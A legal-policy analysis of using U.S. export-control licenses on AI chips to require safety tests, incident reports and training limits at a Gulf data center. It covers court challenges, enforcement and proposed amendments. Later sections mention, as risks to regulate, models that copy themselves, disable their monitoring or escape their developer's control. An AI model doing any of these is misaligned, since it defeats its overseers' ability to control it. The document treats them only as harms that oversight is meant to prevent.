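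In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that ultra vires review is narrow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in Texas, away from any reactor. Texas and a local landowner argued that the commission's general power to license storage did not cover such sites. The Court did not decide whether they were right. It said they had presented a typical argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim, and it held that they had another path to review in any case. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts thought the ruling might limit ultra vires suits more broadly.

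A Gulf exporter could argue that the second reason doesn't apply to it, because ECRA gives license applicants no other path to court. The first reason is a bigger obstacle. The main objection to an evaluation duty is that BIS's general power to attach conditions doesn't extend to tests of someone else's model, and an argument of the same form failed in *NRC v. Texas*.

The exporter would have a stronger case if it relied on a specific statutory command, such as the fee ban, the exemption for informational materials, or section 4821(c). Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain the reasons. That duty would apply if BIS required model evaluations through a general rule, but not if it wrote them into a single license.

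Even a claim based on the fee ban could fail this test. A direct charge for a license would plainly violate the ban. The 25 percent tariff might also violate it, on the better reading, but a court could find the question too close for the violation to be plain. However, the tariff is more open to challenge than a license condition because the President imposed it under Section 232, not ECRA. An importer could therefore challenge it in the Court of International Trade, where section 4821 would not block the case.

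### What Loper Bright changes

Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves. This seems to make it harder for an agency to read "conditions or restrictions" broadly.

Loper Bright has a limited effect on BIS because the Court based its holding on section 706 of the APA, and Congress exempted BIS from that section. In an ultra vires suit, courts still ask whether BIS violated a clear prohibition. The decision widens the gap between BIS and agencies without such an exemption, which lost the benefit of statutory ambiguity that BIS largely keeps.

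A challenger could answer that the Court also relied on a much older principle, that judges decide what the law means. This argument would help a defendant in an enforcement case, where nobody is asking for APA review. Judges have also been willing to reject an agency's reading of the law on a national security matter. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), one of the cases Moloney discusses, the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury Department could not sanction certain cryptocurrency software, because software that nobody can own or control is not "property" under IEEPA.

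BIS would still have arguments under the new approach. As Moloney notes, the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a choice to the agency, and courts give more weight to an interpretation the agency has held consistently. The supercomputer conditions of the 1990s help BIS show a consistent view that it may control what foreign buyers compute, but it has no comparable record on AI evaluations.

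### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court has used this doctrine to reject plans to cancel $430 billion of student debt and to move the country's power plants away from coal. In both cases, the Court found the statute's vague wording insufficient, even though it could have covered the plan.

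*Learning Resources* is the latest major case, and the justices divided over the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps:

- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine. They pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century and that the government itself valued the stakes in trillions of dollars.
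- Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought that ordinary reading of the statute was enough.
- Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have upheld the tariffs, partly because of the President's broad authority in foreign policy.

A safety condition in one license would probably not raise a major question, because the Gulf operator is buying 20,000 chips and the tenants can train elsewhere. Congress also expressly let BIS impose conditions, whereas it did not mention tariffs in IEEPA. A challenger's best reply is that a court should consider the full power BIS claims, not just its first small use. In the tariff case, Roberts stressed that the government's reading would allow a tariff on any product from any country at any rate. The challenger would similarly argue that if BIS can require safety tests in Riyadh, it can require them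 of everyone who needs American chips. This is a fair objection to a broad reading of BIS's power, but it is much weaker if BIS defends only a test for weapons-related abilities, tied to particular chips and to a purpose that Congress listed.

A worldwide scheme would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. If BIS restored the global license requirement and put evaluations, incident reports and a training limit in every license, it would be regulating most of the world's large AI developers outside the United States. It would be doing so through a statute that doesn't mention AI, after decades of never claiming that power. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule is a weak precedent. Bullock et al. concluded in 2024 that existing laws could not support a comprehensive AI licensing system, and that the government should rarely create one without Congress.

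BIS's main argument would be that export controls concern foreign affairs and national security, where Congress often gives the President wide discretion. Roberts rejected that argument for tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". His wording leaves the argument open to BIS, since keeping dangerous technology from enemies overlaps with the President's own responsibilities. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and requiring a French company to test a chatbot looks more like commercial regulation than national defense.

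Commentators disagree about how far the tariff ruling reaches. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, the Court refused to read discretion into a statute just because the subject was foreign affairs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply* (2026) says Thomas and Kavanaugh raised important points about foreign affairs that Roberts and Gorsuch did not fully answer. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may affect delegated powers well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future unsettled.

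Judging by the votes in the tariff case, the doctrine alone might not defeat a worldwide scheme. Only three justices applied it, and the three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs. But Kagan's group could still reject the scheme on an ordinary reading of the statute, as it did with the tariffs. BIS would need at least two votes besides the dissenters', and it would struggle to get them for a scheme with only general safety aims.

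A company that sued BIS would also face a procedural obstacle that the tariff challengers did not. The major questions doctrine counts doubt against the government because it requires clear authorization, but ultra vires review counts doubt in the government's favor because it requires a clear prohibition. The company would have to persuade the court that acting without clear authorization is as bad as violating a specific ban, and *NRC v. Texas* makes that difficult. The major questions doctrine would have more force as a defense to a penalty. Judges might also stretch ultra vires review for a scheme that large, but a challenger couldn't count on it.

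### Who could sue, and who would want to

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that the license condition harms it and that a ruling in its favor would probably fix the harm. The exporter has the clearest injury, because the license restricts its own sale, but it has little reason to sue. If it won, BIS could refuse the license, and the APA exemption would protect the refusal from ordinary review. The Congressional Research Service made the same point about companies that owe the 25 percent payment.

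BIS could strengthen this deterrent by stating in the license that the entire license ends if a court strikes down a safety condition. BIS could not lawfully punish an American company for suing by denying it a license. But it could give another reason for the denial, and the company would have trouble proving that reason false. Section 4815 requires BIS to tell applicants why it denied a license, so the company would at least have a stated reason to challenge.

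The Gulf operator faces the same problem. A foreign company can sue in an American court, as Changji did, but the operator wants chips and has no speech claim, so it would probably negotiate instead. A challenge would be most likely if the operator had already received the whole order and didn't plan to buy more, because it would have less to lose.

An American tenant is a more plausible plaintiff. It has First Amendment rights, and it holds no chip license that BIS could take away. The government would argue that the tenant caused its own injury by renting in Riyadh when it could have trained the same model in Texas. The tenant could reply that BIS had changed the terms on which it does business, which courts often accept as an injury. It might still decide not to sue, since large developers sell to the US government and need its goodwill. If the tenant won, its Saudi landlord could also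 lose its next shipment of chips.

In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders challenged the 25 percent payment indirectly by suing the company in a Delaware state court. They argued that ECRA prohibits the payment, but they asked for access to company records, not an order canceling the arrangement. Shareholders of a chip exporter could bring a similar suit over a safety condition, which would put pressure on the company but leave the condition in place.

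A worldwide scheme would change these incentives. BIS can threaten one exporter with the loss of a license, but it can't credibly threaten to stop all chip exports, because American companies depend on the sales and the government wants them to lead the market. A trade association could also sue on behalf of its members, making it harder for BIS to single out any of them.

### Unlawful terms and unchallenged terms

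A drafter should judge the risk that a condition is illegal separately from the risk that someone will defeat it in court.

| Term | Lawful on the best reading of the law? | Likely court challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays the US government a share of the chips' value for its license | No, because of the fee ban | Unlikely from the exporter, though a direct charge would be easy to attack |
| Tenant hires a qualified evaluator after approval | Probably | Unlikely |
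| Confidential report on tests for weapons and cyberattacks | Probably | Possible from an American tenant, with poor prospects |
| General tests for deception or unreliable advice | Doubtful, because of the weak link to ECRA's purposes | Unlikely, and hard to win without a specific prohibition |
| American tenant needs permission to publish a model | Probably not, because of the First Amendment | Fairly likely, with good prospects |
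| All three safety conditions in licenses worldwide | Probably not without new legislation | Likely, though section 4821 is a serious obstacle |

BIS would be most tempted to add the general tests to the Gulf license, since quite possibly no court would ever rule on them. But officials have to follow the statute whether or not anyone sues, and a court could still reject the condition years later. If BIS tried to fine the operator three years after delivery, the operator could argue for the first time that Congress never authorized the tests. By then the chips would be running in Riyadh, and BIS could no longer block the shipment.

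## Enforcing a condition against a foreign data center

Suppose a tenant in the Riyadh data center trains a model past 10^25 FLOP and releases it without running the required tests. The operator notices that the tenant never sent a BIS receipt number but doesn't cut off access, because the tenant is its biggest customer. Both have broken the terms, and American officials can't enter the building without permission. To enforce the terms, BIS has to discover the breach, prove it, and identify something it can take away that the operator or the tenant wants to keep.

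### How BIS would learn of the breach

The operator might report its own breach. BIS generally reduces fines for companies that disclose violations voluntarily, though a report that the license already requires may not count as voluntary. Under the *Penalties* section of the U.S. Code, failing to file a report that a license requires is itself a violation, and anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a license must correct it in writing when the facts change. BIS could therefore fine an operator for missing the 72-hour deadline even if nobody could prove what the model had done.

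If the license requires an outside auditor, the auditor could find the breach by comparing the operator's usage records with its receipts. American officials could also visit the site. ECRA authorizes checks after shipment, but an ordinary license for a site in Saudi Arabia should include the consent to inspections that VEU operators sign.

Under an October 2022 policy, BIS starts the process of adding a company to its Unverified List if 60 days pass without the on-site check, and to the Entity List if another 60 pass. Exporters can't use license exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List. BIS enforcement official Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee that BIS had added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China for failing to schedule timely checks.

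Once BIS suspects a breach, it can demand records and issue subpoenas, and a federal court can punish anyone who refuses. These powers work well against an American exporter or tenant. A Saudi operator with no American assets could ignore a subpoena, and in practice BIS would respond by stopping shipments to the operator.

### Sanctions and current amounts

| Sanction | Maximum or effect | What the government needs |
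|---|---|---|
| Suspending or revoking the license | No further shipments under it | No proof of a violation |
| Civil penalty | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | A violation, usually without proof of intent, and a chance for a hearing |
| Criminal penalty | $1 million fine per violation; up to 20 years in prison for individuals; forfeiture of property | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was willful |
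| Denial order | The company may not take part in transactions involving items under the EAR | A violation or conviction, or an imminent violation for a temporary order |
| Entity List | Suppliers need a license to ship to the company | Reasonable cause to believe it acts against US security or foreign policy |

The $374,474 figure comes from *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the Code of Federal Regulations and has not changed since 2025. The White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left it without the October 2025 price data that the formula requires (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

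The maximum penalty for an illegal chip sale is usually twice the transaction value. If an H100 costs $30,000, 5,000 of them cost $150 million and the maximum penalty is $300 million. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, says in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that this was the statutory maximum. The equipment was therefore presumably worth about $126 million.

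If an operator skips an evaluation, it is unclear what transaction value should determine the penalty. BIS would argue that the relevant transaction is the shipment of chips. The operator would argue that a missing test report involves no transaction, which would limit the penalty to $374,474. A company spending $600 million on chips could treat that as a minor cost. The license should therefore state that the operator's permission to use each lot of chips depends on meeting the safety terms, which would give BIS a better basis for using the lot's full value to set the penalty.

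Peters told Congress that ECRA's fines are too low to deter violators. At the same hearing, he suggested that penalties might start at four times the transaction's value (IANS, 2026).

For a foreign company that needs American technology, a denial order can be much worse than a fine. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American goods to Iran and promised to discipline the employees involved. BIS found that ZTE had paid many of them bonuses and then lied about it. In April 2018 BIS issued a denial order that barred ZTE from buying American parts and software, and within weeks the company stopped its main operations. To get the order lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. ZTE had broken a settlement, not a license condition, but a Gulf operator that planned to keep buying Nvidia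 chips would be similarly vulnerable.

### Exporter, operator and tenant

The exporter is the easiest to punish, since it is usually American and holds the license. But if it passed the terms on properly and had no reason to suspect a problem, it has done nothing wrong when a tenant skips a test two years later. Once it learns of the breach, it can be liable for what it does next, because ECRA forbids anyone to sell, use or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it, unless BIS authorizes the activity. A server company that knew a model was untested could be liable for repairing the machines that trained it.

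The operator is liable for the duties BIS imposes on it, such as cutting off a tenant without a receipt. BIS fines foreign companies for failures of this kind. It imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte Management, a German company that builds chip factories, for failing to prevent transfers inside a foreign country to companies on the Entity List.

The tenant never applied for a license, but ECRA also covers anyone who causes or aids a violation. It prohibits false statements too, including those made to BIS through someone else, so a tenant that gave the operator a forged receipt number would be liable.

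A French tenant or Saudi operator may have no assets in the United States from which the government could collect a fine. BIS can still cut either off from American technology. Under ECRA, it can also bar a convicted company from exports for up to ten years and extend the ban to affiliates.

### Proving a breach

An inspector can check for missing chips by comparing the serial numbers in a data center with the shipping records, which doesn't require settling any disputed definition. If the license allows 10,000 chips in Riyadh and 400 are missing, the operator has to explain where they went.

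A duty to "adequately test models for dangerous capabilities" leaves far more to argue about. The tenant's expert would testify that two weeks of testing was adequate, BIS's expert would disagree, and an administrative law judge would have to decide between them. The tenant could also argue that it had no fair warning. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its own rule but threw out the fine because the company could not have known that reading from the rule. A criminal case would be even harder because prosecutors would have to prove that the tenant knew it was breaking the law.

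For these reasons, the condition should require acts that leave records. To prove that a tenant skipped an evaluation, BIS would need to show:

- that the model passed 10^25 FLOP, from the tenant's training logs or its own description of the model
- that the tenant released the model or moved it out, from a public launch or the data center's network logs (the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a transfer is hard to miss)
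- that no results had reached BIS by then, from BIS's own files

A tenant that tests an early version of a model and releases a more capable one is harder to catch. The condition could require the tenant to send BIS a hash of the tested weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An inspector could then check whether the released model is the one the tenant tested. The tenant would also need to report later versions, or every routine update would look like a breach.

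The training limit is numerical but harder to check than a chip count. The operator's records can show that a tenant complied if it used fewer than 14 million chip-hours. A higher total doesn't prove a breach, because H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak need about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. A tenant that used 30 million may also have been running finished models or several smaller training runs.

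BIS would then need the tenant's training logs, copies of the model saved during training, or testimony from an engineer. It could also estimate the total computation from the model's size and the amount of training data, since training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters would pass 10^26 FLOP at about 42 trillion tokens. The tenant could lie about either number, so the condition should require it to keep the logs for at least five years, the normal time limit for bringing a penalty case.

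### BIS's capacity to check

BIS had 299 enforcement positions in July 2026 and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, according to Kessler (2026) in *FY27 BIS Budget*. He told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee, said in February that only 11 export control officers were conducting end-use checks overseas. The figures may count different jobs, or BIS may have added people in between. On either count, at most 25 people overseas cover every controlled item, from machine tools to chemicals.

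BIS carried out about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, which Kurland described as the most it had ever conducted. But a typical check establishes whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is genuine. Reading a training log takes different skills, and an inspector might need several days at one data center.

The administration asked Congress for 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials overseas in fiscal year 2027, along with 38 positions for engineers and other specialists in BIS's licensing branch. BIS probably doesn't have these people yet, because a temporary law mostly keeps agencies at 2026 spending levels until December 11. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that even the existing terms for chip sales to China are difficult to audit and enforce.

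BIS could enforce the condition on a handful of Gulf licenses by requiring the operator to pay an outside auditor and visiting only suspicious sites itself, but it doesn't currently have enough staff to do this for hundreds of data centers.

### Shipping in four lots

Suppose BIS licenses the 20,000 H100s in four lots of 5,000, with each lot depending on compliance so far, and discovers a breach after the second lot has shipped. It can withhold the remaining 10,000 chips, worth about $300 million at $30,000 each, and leave the operator with half-empty halls and some 13 megawatts of unused power. But it has no simple way to recover the 10,000 already in Riyadh. American officials can seize goods in the United States, and a criminal court can order forfeiture after a conviction, but neither can remove a server from a Saudi building without Saudi help.

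The operator could also continue the forbidden work more slowly. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 292 days instead of 146.

The Commerce Department faced the problem of enforcing license conditions on a foreign buyer in the 1990s. In 1994, it licensed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to sell machine tools from an Ohio plant to a Chinese state company that planned to build civilian airliners. The licenses required the buyer to use the tools for that program and to store them in one place until a new machining center was ready. By 1995, six of the tools had turned up in Nanchang, at a factory that also did military work. GAO investigated and found that this violated key license conditions.

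The department suspended the licenses for the machines that had not yet shipped, but it couldn't retrieve the six in Nanchang. It refused to let them stay there and eventually approved moving them to an airliner factory in Shanghai. In 2001, McDonnell Douglas paid $2.12 million to settle civil charges over the sale. The Chinese buyer's American subsidiary pleaded no contest in a criminal case and paid a fine. The government punished the breach, but it took six years, and the penalties fell on the companies it could reach in the United States. The large recent penalties that Peters and Kessler listed for Congress, such as the one against Applied Materials, mostly concern illegal exports rather than broken license conditions.

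Staged delivery can protect a safety condition only if BIS can see whether the operator complies before the last lot ships. If the lots arrive three months apart, the first 5,000 chips can take a model past 10^25 FLOP in about two months, so BIS could see how the operator and its tenants handle an evaluation before it releases the later lots. But even if every chip went straight into a single run at the same speed, the run would not pass the training limit of 10^26 FLOP until about nine days after the fourth lot arrived, when BIS had nothing left to withhold. (A run at 8 bits could get there about a week after the third lot.) To protect the limit, BIS would have to hold back the last lot for a year or more, or rely on the operator's wish for newer chips.

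Withholding chips works only if the buyer can't easily get them elsewhere, which is mostly the case at present. The main alternatives to Nvidia, such as AMD's chips, are also American designs that BIS controls, so the likeliest outside supplier is China's Huawei. In February 2026, Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee that oversees export enforcement, said it was unclear whether Huawei had made any AI chips without a stockpile smuggled from TSMC. That doubt is now somewhat dated, because the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Supply is still a problem. Epoch AI found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones use more energy for the same work (*What Huawei's Horinger data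 center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). BIS also warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate the EAR. A Gulf operator would probably accept a modest evaluation duty rather than rebuild its data center around Huawei, but a heavy condition, or a few more years of Chinese progress, could change that.

### Keeping leverage after delivery

| Method | Effect on chips already delivered | Main weakness |
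|---|---|---|
| Staged delivery | None | Ends with the last lot |
| Renewable authorization | Makes further use illegal if BIS doesn't renew | Someone still has to stop the use; lenders will dislike it |
| Spare parts and software updates | Wears them down slowly | Takes years and may weaken security |
| Host-government enforcement | Can shut them down or seize them | Depends on the host's willingness |

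**Renewable authorizations.** An export license normally lasts four years, but its expiry only stops new shipments. VEU status has no time limit at all, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*. For renewal to matter after delivery, BIS would have to put the time limit on the use of the chips:

> The operator may let tenants use the licensed chips for training runs above 10^25 FLOP until December 31, 2028, and after that date only if BIS renews this permission.

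If BIS refused to renew, further large runs would violate the license, and any supplier that knowingly serviced the chips involved would risk violating the law too. The rest of the data center's business could continue, so this threat is more believable than a threat to shut down everything. But a bank may hesitate to finance a data center whose most valuable use could become illegal in two years. Clear renewal criteria and an early decision would ease that concern.

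**Spare parts and updates.** Chips in large clusters fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have roughly 900 such faults a year. A restart fixes some of these, so an operator that couldn't get replacements would probably lose less than a tenth of its computing power in the first year. It could also stockpile parts beforehand.

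Withholding software updates is a poor way to enforce a condition. The chips would keep running on the old software, and the lack of security fixes would make it easier to steal model weights, which is one of the harms BIS is trying to prevent. BIS should therefore let suppliers keep providing security fixes even when it cuts off everything else. Some proposals would build location checks into chips, but BIS has no way to turn off an ordinary H100 remotely.

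Saudi authorities can enter the data center, question its staff and order the operator to disconnect a tenant, and no American agency can do any of this on its own. Any agreement the United States reaches with the Saudi government before the chips ship should name the Saudi agency responsible, set a deadline for it to act on an American request and let American officials attend the inspection. However, Gulf governments often own the companies they would be policing, and inspectors might act slowly if the tenant were training a model for a Saudi ministry.

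BIS could put pressure on the government as well as the operator. In its November 2026 rule, BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls and consider responses such as import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. BIS made that threat to stop Chinese companies from evading its rules. The same threat would be much less believable over a missed safety test, because the United States would risk its relations with a close partner over a breach that may have harmed nobody. A narrower response, such as pausing new chip licenses for that operator until the Saudi agency acts, would be easier to carry out.

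## What Congress would need to add

Careful drafting can solve many of the problems with the three Gulf conditions, but some of the problems come from ECRA itself.

None of ECRA's purposes plainly covers an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. A President could declare that preventing this is US foreign policy, but the next President could withdraw the declaration.

BIS also has no general power over computing services or AI training, and can regulate them only through a chip that needs a license. Even if Congress broadened the statute's purpose, a requirement to run evaluations unrelated to weapons or military use would be vulnerable to legal challenge, because those evaluations reveal little about how a tenant is using the chips.

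BIS could amend its own rules to require licenses for chips going to Italy or Kenya, or to American companies in Malaysia. But if it did this to impose safety conditions everywhere, it would face a problem under the major questions doctrine, and its license requirements still would not cover a data center in Texas.

### The pending bills

Most of the chip bills now before Congress are about China. Several may soon become law as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip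 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last one the negotiators needed, and they expected to release the package within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

| Bill | Main new power | Status in early December 2026 | Rules on AI evaluations, AI incidents or training limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | License foreign persons' remote use of controlled items | Passed the House in January; pending in the Senate | None |
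| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Require location checks or audits for chips abroad | Cleared a House committee; due to join the defense bill | None, only reports of possible diversion or tampering |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875 and S. 4456) | Restrict chip sales to countries of concern and let Congress review licenses | Cleared a House committee; due to join the defense bill, with added language on remote access | None |
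| ENFORCE Act (2024) | Control exports of AI systems that threaten national security | Expired in January 2025 | None |
| Defense bill for 2027 | Combines the Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH Acts with the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment | Not yet passed; final text expected in December | None in the chip bills it would absorb |

**Remote Access Security Act.** This bill would help BIS the most. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that it would authorize BIS to regulate remote access as well as exports. The House passed it 369 to 22. The *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that this use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also add remote access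 to section 4813(a)(5), which lets BIS attach conditions to licenses.

BIS could then require a French tenant to get its own license before using the H100s in Riyadh from Paris, and could put the safety conditions in that license instead of relying on the operator's rental contract. It could do the same if the chips were in Frankfurt, because the EAR cover an H100 in either city. It couldn't require such a license from an American tenant, because the definition covers only foreign persons. Each condition would still have to serve a purpose in section 4811. The bill adds references to remote access to that section, but no new purpose.

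The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $12 million through 2031. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported data center chips have gone somewhere forbidden. The check could be location software, an inventory or an on-site audit.

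Huizenga's text would apply to chips sent to any foreign country, so it would cover a German data center that needs no license. A bill on safety conditions could apply just as broadly. But Huizenga's text deals only with diversion and expressly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, so it wouldn't give BIS a way to stop a forbidden training run.

Faisal reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would contractually require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track chips for US government audits. A chip seller could ask for model evaluations in the same way in countries where BIS has no license to attach them to, but no current law requires it to.

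Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House as H.R. 6875 in December 2025. The Senate version is S. 4456. Both bills would require licenses for chips going to China and several other countries of concern. At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and all the license conditions. Congress could then block the sale by enacting a joint resolution (*AI OVERWATCH Act*, U.S. Congress, 2025). A later version would ban sales of the most advanced chips to those countries for 18 months, down from two years, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

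Saudi Arabia isn't a country of concern in either bill, but the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress), as introduced, could still affect the Gulf case. It would let a "trusted United States person" ship chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual license. If Microsoft qualified, it could install H100s in Riyadh, and BIS would have no license to attach a safety condition to.

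The Commerce Department would write the standards for trusted status, which the bill says must include security measures, customer checks, annual audits or attestations, and a rule that most of the company's computing power stays in the United States. None of these requirements concerns what a model can do, but the list is a minimum, so the department could try to add model evaluations. If the final defense bill keeps this exemption, safety conditions will apply to fewer data centers than they could now.

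The **ENFORCE Act**, an older bill, came closest to treating AI development as a subject of export control. It would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, as well as some of Americans' activities related to those systems. That might have given BIS direct authority over an American tenant in Riyadh. A House committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four chip bills that lawmakers were pressing for last month, and the ENFORCE Act isn't among them.

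### Whether these bills help or hurt BIS

A challenger could cite the bills against BIS. If BIS needs a new act to control remote access, it presumably lacks that power today. And if Congress writes pages of rules on AI chips, all of them about security, it presumably didn't think BIS could use chip licenses for safety.

This argument is weak while the bills are pending, because the court in *Changji Esquel* gave little weight to an unenacted bill. If a bill became law, its remote-access language would strengthen the argument, mainly against section 744.24, the November rule on data centers with large Chinese customers, because that rule comes closest to regulating remote access under existing law. BIS could fix this by reissuing the rule under its new power. The Gulf conditions are less vulnerable to the argument because they govern chips that BIS has licensed.

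Parts of the bills would help BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to explain how its license conditions support a finding that the buyer won't assist a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Congress would be unlikely to require this if it thought that conditions could only limit where a chip may go. BIS could also point out that Congress had amended section 4813(a)(5) without narrowing the words "conditions or restrictions", months after BIS used them to control the transfer of model weights. A careful judge might give this second point little weight, because the amendment only inserts "remote access" into a list.

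 Few members of Congress are likely to have had model weights in mind.

The greater danger for BIS is a bill that expressly lets it require AI evaluations and then fails. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the power plant case, the Supreme Court held it against the agency that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs. One failed bill is not much of a record, but sponsors should still protect the powers BIS already has. Huizenga's text preserves "any other enforcement authority", which may not cover licensing. A safer clause would be:

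> Nothing in this Act limits the authority that the Secretary had before its enactment to impose conditions on a license.

### Model amendments

Three short amendments would close most of the gaps. The first adds a purpose at the end of section 4811(2):

> To reduce the risk that an artificial intelligence model trained on items controlled under this part will cause mass casualties, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape its developer's control, whether or not any person intends that result.

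The last phrase matters most because it covers accidents. The amendment leaves out consumer harm. Including it would make BIS a general regulator of AI products and would probably lose the bill many votes.

A purpose doesn't settle what a license condition may require, so Congress should also add this at the end of section 4813(a)(5):

> Conditions under this paragraph may require any person that trains a model on the licensed items to evaluate the model for the risks described in section 4811(2), to report incidents involving those risks, and to get approval for any training run above a size that the Secretary sets by regulation and reviews each year. A condition lasts for the period stated in the license, even if the items no longer need a license. No condition may require anyone to get permission to publish a model.

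The second sentence keeps the Gulf conditions in force if Saudi Arabia gains the status the UAE has now. The third prevents BIS from imposing the term most likely to violate the First Amendment.

Neither change helps where no one needs a license. For that, Congress could add a new power to section 4813(a):

> Require a license for any person, including a United States person, to use advanced integrated circuits in a foreign country for a training run above the size set under paragraph (5), whether or not the export of the circuits required a license.

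This would require Congress to grant matching authority in section 4812(a), where the Remote Access Security Act makes a similar addition. It would cover American tenants, American-owned data centers in Malaysia and everyone in Germany or Kenya. It would also make a French company ask the US government before training a large model in Frankfurt, on chips its landlord may have bought years earlier. European governments would object strongly. Congress could soften this by exempting countries whose own laws require equivalent tests and reports.

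| Condition in the Gulf case | With the new purpose | With express power over conditions | With power over training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models before deployment | Tests for loss of control gain a clear aim, but BIS's power to order them is still disputed | BIS can order the tests | Developers in Frankfurt can face the same duty |
| Report serious incidents | Reports of a model copying itself or disabling its monitoring become easier to defend | The duty clearly binds tenants and survives a change in Saudi Arabia's status | Developers that never use licensed chips must report too |
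| No run above 10^26 FLOP without approval | BIS has an aim for the limit but still needs evidence for the number | BIS can require approval, with a number set by public regulation | A tenant can't escape by finishing the run in another foreign country |

The power over training abroad would not cover training inside the United States. A duty on domestic training isn't an export control, and Congress would do better to write it as a separate law. Until it does, a developer could avoid the conditions by moving its training to the United States, which some members of Congress might see as an advantage.

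### An international agreement instead of a statute

BIS could get a firmer purpose without new legislation, because section 4811 already refers to international agreements. The President could create a "declared international obligation" under paragraph (1) by signing an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, doesn't need a two-thirds vote of the Senate. For the looser subparagraph (2)(E), a signed memorandum that isn't legally binding should be enough.

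The content matters more than the form. The United States, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which endorses safety testing for advanced AI but doesn't commit any government to require it. A court could fairly say that a Gulf license condition carries out no commitment in that declaration. A usable memorandum would be closer to this:

> The United States will make its approval of advanced chips for Saudi Arabia conditional on tests of covered models for the abilities listed in the annex, and on reports of model incidents. Saudi Arabia will require the same tests and reports under its own law.

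In the American half, the United States promises only what BIS can deliver through licenses. It could not honestly promise that all its developers will run the tests, because Executive Order 14409 makes their cooperation voluntary.

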